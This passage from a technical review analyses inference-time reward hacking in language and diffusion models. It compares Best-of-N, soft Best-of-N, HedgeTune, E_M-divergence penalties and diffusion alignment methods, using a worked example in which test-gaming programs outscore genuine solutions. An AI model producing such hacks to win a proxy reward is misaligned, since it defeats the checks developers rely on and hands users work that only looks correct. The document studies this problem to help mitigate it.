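Here A is the average of exp(βr) over a pool made up of y and N − 1 other drafts, and E averages over those other drafts. When N is large, A is nearly always close to Z, the base model's average of exp(βr). So p_N(y) approaches the tilted distribution, base(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z.

The number of drafts this takes depends on β. Aminian and colleagues show that

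KL(tilted ‖ p_N) ≤ log( 1 + (C − 1)/N ), where C = E_base[exp(2βr)] / ( E_base[exp(βr)] )²

In the programming example, where genuine solutions score 0.9 and the much rarer hacks score 1.0, C is 23 at β = 5 and about 3,600 at β = 50. With a thousand drafts, the bound is 0.022 at β = 5. Reaching the same bound at β = 50 takes about 160,000 drafts.

A small pool has its own protective effect. Because y is in the pool, A can't be smaller than exp(βr(y))/N, and p_N(y) is therefore at most N · base(y) at every β. This is the quantilizer's limit with 1/N in place of q. The table gives the share of hacks in the programming example:

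| Drafts | Soft, β = 5 | Soft, β = 50 | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.47% | 0.99% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.74% | 8.9% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.77% | 42% | 63% |
| No limit | 0.78% | 60% | 100% |

Soft selection keeps the hack rate low at β = 5 for any number of drafts, but at β = 50 it is hardly safer than Best-of-N until the pool reaches thousands of drafts.

Comparing the two methods at the same N makes soft selection look better than it is. With 100 drafts and β = 5, soft selection hacks 0.47% of the time and returns a genuine solution 35% of the time, while Best-of-100 hacks 1.0% of the time and returns a genuine solution 63% of the time. Best-of-47 matches the 0.47% hack rate and returns a genuine solution 37% of the time, with fewer than half the drafts. In this example, the lower hack rate at β = 5 comes from weaker selection, which Best-of-N can also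 achieve with a smaller N.

### The test with a strong and a weak reward model

Aminian and colleagues tested soft Best-of-N with OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, on AttaQ, a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They compared a strong reward model of 8 billion parameters (ArmoRM) with a weaker one of 7 billion (Beaver), and used GPT-4o's ratings of how harmless each chosen answer was as a stand-in for the true reward. With the weaker reward model, the ratings fell when N became large, and softer selection reduced the fall.

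They plot these results as curves without a table, so the size of the effect is hard to state. The printed instructions to GPT-4o also define scores of 0, 1 and 2 but then list 1, 2 and 3 as the options. More importantly, they conclude that for a given N some β does better than Best-of-N. This comparison holds the number of drafts fixed and lets both proxy reward and KL divergence differ. They don't ask whether Best-of-N with fewer drafts would have done as well as the best soft setting, and the programming example suggests that it might.

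Their theory explains why an intermediate β can be best. They bound the gap in true reward between the best possible model and soft Best-of-N, and with unlimited drafts the bound has two parts:

√ε_β · ( √C_proxy + √C_true ) + (log C_true)/β

The number ε_β measures the proxy's squared error, and a larger β gives more weight to the largest errors. C_proxy is 1 divided by the base model's probability of producing an output with the top proxy reward, and C_true is the same for the true reward. Raising β makes the first part larger and the second smaller. For ordinary Best-of-N, the second part is zero, but ε becomes the largest squared error on any output.

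The bounds are very loose. In the programming example, with a true reward of 1 for genuine solutions and 0 for everything else, the bound is 110 for Best-of-N and about 7 for soft selection at β = 5, although the gap can never exceed 1. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller gap, so the theory shows how soft selection could help but doesn't prove that it does.

### Where the true reward turns

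Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study hard and soft selection together. They convert each proxy reward into its percentile u, the fraction of the base model's drafts that score lower. The best of N drafts then has a percentile with density N · u^(N−1), so Best-of-N produces each output with probability

p(y) = N · base(y) · u(y)^(N−1) = N · base(y) · exp( (N − 1) · log u(y) )

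Best-of-N sampling draws from exactly a tilted distribution, with log u as the reward and β = N − 1, where u is the percentile of a sample's reward under the base model. Best-of-2, for example, samples in proportion to the base probability times the percentile. Hard selection from a limited pool is therefore already a form of proportional sampling, so it's no surprise that both show the rise and fall of true reward that Gao and colleagues measured.

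Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem about families of distributions like these, including Best-of-N and the tilted distribution. As selection gets stronger, the average true reward keeps rising, keeps falling, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but hacking (the rise and then fall) is only one of these four possibilities.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose one program in a million in the programming example is correct and also earns a speed bonus that lifts it above the hacks. The average true reward of Best-of-N is then 94.5% at N = 500, 5.5% at N = 50,000 and 63% at N = 1,000,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold for Best-of-N and the tilted distribution if the true reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy reward increases, as in the original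 example.

Their method for choosing the stopping point, HedgeTune, looks for the place where the average true reward stops rising. For the tilted distribution p\*, differentiating the average of the true reward V with respect to β gives

d/dβ E_p\*[V] = E_p\*[V · r] − E_p\*[V] · E_p\*[r]

The right-hand side is the covariance of true and proxy reward among the sampler's own outputs. Raising β helps as long as the sampler's higher-scoring outputs are also better on average. In the programming example, the covariance reaches zero near β = 11, where the average proxy reward equals 0.9, the score of a genuine solution.

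HedgeTune works as follows:

1. Draw drafts from the base model and score each one with both the proxy and the true reward.
2. Convert the proxy rewards to percentiles.
3. Reweight the drafts to estimate how fast the average true reward changes as the setting (N or β) increases. For Best-of-N, this rate is the average over the drafts of the true reward times (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1).
4. Search numerically for the setting at which the rate is zero.

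The rate is also zero at the bottom of a dip, so a developer should check that the true reward is lower on both sides. The method also needs true rewards for the calibration drafts, which Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation. They suggest that a stronger, more expensive judge could be used once to supply them.

Their controlled experiment used 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt from a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy equalled the true reward except among the answers with the highest proxy scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. When this reversal affected the top 5% of answers, soft selection with the best β earned about 10% more true reward than Best-of-N with about 50 or more drafts. This compares a tuned method with an untuned one, although HedgeTune can also choose the best N for Best-of-N.

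A more realistic experiment trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning β in soft selection and tuning N in Best-of-N both avoided the fall in true reward. When the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was β = 0, which is the same as using the base model. This suggests that the benefit comes from choosing where to stop optimizing, which either method allows. Soft selection's practical advantage is that a developer with a large pool of answers can lower β and keep them all.

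Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of drafts from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and keeps the best. The resulting distribution is close to the tilted distribution over percentiles. When the two have the same average proxy percentile, their KL divergences from the base model differ by at most 0.007. A developer could use Best-of-Poisson to approximate an ideal proportional sampler at many values of β without training a model for each.

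Percentiles, like the coarser scores discussed earlier, remove the influence of extreme scores. The heavy-tailed failures that Kwa and colleagues describe therefore can't occur in this form, but rare hacks at the top of the ranking can still occur.

### A variant whose performance doesn't decay with N

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) instead measures success by win rate, the probability that the chosen answer beats a fresh answer from the base model according to the true reward, with ties counting half. It measures the proxy's error by how often the proxy disagrees with the true reward when comparing two ordinary answers. The paper proves that if this error is small, Best-of-N with a well-chosen N has the best win rate that any method can guarantee from the same drafts, up to constant factors.

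The choice of N matters because a proxy can be nearly perfect on ordinary pairs and still fail on the samples it scores highest. In the programming example, the proxy's error on pairs is about 0.01% because few pairs contain a hack, yet best-of-10,000 hacks 63% of the time.

To remove this dependence on N, Sriraman and Block add a penalty based on a quantity called the E_M-divergence:

E_M(p ‖ base) = Σ max( p(y) − M · base(y), 0 )

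It adds up the amounts by which p's probabilities for outputs exceed M times their base probabilities. If it is zero, no output has become more than M times as likely, the same limit a quantilizer has with q = 1/M. With M = 100, a system that kept it at zero would write hacks at most 1% of the time in the programming example, however many drafts it drew. They prove that with suitable regularization, their variant is optimal and its win rate doesn't decline as N grows.

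The phrase "provably eliminates reward-hacking" in the abstract means that drawing more drafts no longer lowers the win rate. Some of the chosen answers can still be hacks. The win rate also counts a harmful answer and a slightly disappointing one as one loss each, and Sriraman and Block show that a small error on pairs doesn't guarantee a high average true reward. The result doesn't favour soft selection in general. Both of Sriraman and Block's optimal methods match the strength of selection to the proxy, and they observe that an earlier variant with a different divergence penalty mostly lost to well-tuned Best-of-N in practice.

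### Weighing the proxy against the base model

One controlled experiment varies the accuracy of the proxy itself and samples exactly from the target. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, generalize the tilted distribution to

p(y) = base(y)^α · exp(βr(y)) / Z

The exponent α sets how much weight the base model's probabilities get. The method extends to several language models and reward models by adding up their weighted scores. Wang and colleagues call this a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, because each language model contributes a log probability, and each reward model a reward, as its opinion. A developer fits the weights on a small set of examples whose true reward is known. Wang and colleagues describe HedgeTune as essentially the case of one reward model with α = 1 and β no lower than zero.

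The experiment used multiple-choice science questions with two to five options. The base model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which handles images and text. An artificial proxy picked the correct answer at a rate the researchers controlled. Because there were so few possible outputs, they could sample exactly from the target distribution. They fitted α and β on 200 questions at each level of proxy accuracy and tested on the other 4,041.

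Sampling from the base model gave 63.4% accuracy, and always taking its most likely answer gave 66.1%. Following the proxy alone matched the proxy's accuracy, so a maximizer with a 50% accurate proxy did worse than the base model. The tuned mixture generally beat both the base model and the proxy. As the proxy got worse, the mixture's accuracy declined smoothly to the base model's level. With α = 1, the fitted β fell to zero once the proxy's accuracy was about 40%, roughly the rate of random guessing. When the researchers allowed negative values, β went below zero for still worse proxies, because a proxy that is wrong more often than chance is evidence against the answer it picks.

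Bayes' rule gives the same pattern. Suppose a proxy is right with probability a, picks among the wrong answers at random when it errs, and gives its chosen answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. With k options, the tilted distribution is the correct posterior when

β = log( a(k − 1) / (1 − a) )

For four options, the right β is 3.3 if the proxy is right 90% of the time, 1.9 at 70%, zero at 25% and negative below that. The right β therefore depends on how accurate the proxy is, which a developer can't tell from the proxy's scores. Wang and colleagues used true labels to find their weights, so their results show how well a tuned sampler does, but not what happens when β is chosen without labels. The artificial errors also include no rare exploits.

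Their other experiment compares soft and hard selection with the same weights. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 draft answers to each school mathematics problem, and all four judged them. The researchers fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested on 1,119. When Gemma 3 1B wrote the drafts, the weights were 33.9 for Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest model, and about zero for Gemma itself. Sampling with these weights tended to beat Best-of-N with any single judge or with the unweighted sum, and its accuracy rose more steadily as the number of drafts increased.

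Once calibration had corrected the score, always keeping the draft with the highest weighted score did even better than sampling, so the improvement over the Best-of-N baselines came from a better score. This held except when Phi-3.5-mini wrote the drafts, where all methods were within a few percentage points of each other.

### Image generators at the same proxy score

An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until an image is left. Developers often tune these models on an aesthetic score, a learned prediction of how people would rate an image's appearance. Optimizing too hard for this score produces images that score well but look alike or ignore the prompt.

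*Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) samples from the tilted distribution without training the generator. Its method, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a group of partly finished images, estimates the reward each will get when finished, and repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops the others. The method strengthens the tilt gradually.

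*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares this sampler with several methods that fine-tune the generator, including DDPO and DRaFT. DDPO uses reinforcement learning and learns from scores alone, as PPO does for text. DRaFT uses the gradient of the reward to work out how to change the model so that the score goes up.

The paper's own method, DAV, alternates between two steps. It searches for images that follow the current model's distribution tilted by the reward, then trains the model to imitate them. Each round tilts an already tilted model, so the effective β keeps growing. A version called DAV-KL adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.

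All methods started from Stable Diffusion v1.5 and used 40 simple prompts about animals. ImageReward, a separate model trained on human preferences, served as the check. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between images:

| Method | Aesthetic score (proxy) | ImageReward (check) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
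| Sampler of Kim and colleagues | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

DRaFT and the sampler happened to reach the same proxy score, but DRaFT's images had lost most of the base model's ImageReward, while the sampler's had gained a little and were as varied as the base model's. Earlier stopping can't explain this difference, because both had raised the proxy by the same amount. Lee and colleagues also used the last checkpoints of DRaFT and DDPO before over-optimization, so the table doesn't show those methods at their worst.

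A gap in this direction fits the theory, since the tilted distribution reaches a given average proxy reward with the smallest possible KL divergence. Training that follows the reward's gradient can reach the same score while doing much more damage. But a reward maximizer with a KL penalty has the same optimum, and the table has no row for DDPO or DRaFT with that penalty. It also doesn't report KL divergence.

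The 0.88 gap is also less certain than it looks. Each figure is an average of three runs, and DRaFT's ImageReward had a standard deviation of 0.64 between runs, so the gap is about 2.4 standard errors. ImageReward is a learned model that can make mistakes, and no people rated the images.

DAV shows that a high proxy score need not come with a worse score on the check. It reached a proxy score of 8.04, well above DRaFT's, and its ImageReward was slightly higher than the base model's. Lee and colleagues also varied the strength of the tilt within their own method, which isolates the effect of β. They found the familiar trade-off, in which stronger tilting raised the reward but risked over-optimization, and weaker tilting kept the images more varied.

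They repeated the study on DNA sequences meant to switch genes on. They trained two predictors of the same design on separate halves of the data, using one to supply the reward and the other only to evaluate. DAV gave the best balance of predicted activity and variety, and its sequences resembled natural ones more closely than those of the competing methods. Because the two predictors share a design, they may have learned some of the same errors, which this check would miss. DAV also did well on a more independent check, a separately trained classifier that predicts whether DNA is accessible in cells.

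### A GFlowNet for images

*Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with a GFlowNet objective. The usual objectives match log probabilities, but this one matches their gradients, so training can use the reward's gradient. Because the reward models predict the logarithm of the reward, the target R(y)^β · base(y) is the tilted distribution.

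Liu and colleagues also derive a version whose target omits the base model, and they warn that a generator trained on it may over-optimize the reward and forget what natural images look like. So in their account, too, it is the base model in the target that protects against this. They conclude that their method balances training speed, variety and closeness to the original model better than earlier methods.

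Their measures are the reward, the variance of image features, and the distance between the tuned model's images and the original model's. None of these is an independent judgement of quality. Images that exploit the reward model and images that people would prefer both raise the reward, so the study supports the claim about variety but provides little evidence about reward hacking.

### From images to text

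Maximizing an image reward with gradients makes reward hacking easy, because pixel values are continuous and tiny changes that mean nothing to a viewer can raise the score. According to *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025), methods that sample from the tilted distribution are prone to this too, because they also work directly on pixels or on a compressed version of them. Text has no such tiny changes, and PPO and GRPO don't use the reward's gradient, so part of DRaFT's disadvantage may not apply to language models.

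Image generators and language models also typically fail in different ways. An over-optimized image generator drifts away from the prompt and from natural-looking pictures. The base model assigns very low probability to the resulting images, so keeping it in the target works well against this failure. A language model's hack can be ordinary, fluent text that the base model is as likely to write as a genuine solution, so keeping the base model in the target does little to suppress it.

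Sampling is also easier for images than for text. A half-finished image allows a rough guess at the final one, and both samplers use these guesses to discard poor candidates early. One can seldom tell from half a program whether the finished program will pass its tests. For text, soft Best-of-N selects only among complete drafts, and at a high β it needs far more of them than a developer can practically generate.

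The comparison between DDPO and DAV-KL is the closest to language-model training, since DDPO works much like PPO. DAV-KL had a slightly higher proxy score (6.99 against 6.83) and a much higher ImageReward (1.13 against 0.27). But DDPO's ImageReward had a standard deviation of 1.01 over three runs, so the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors.
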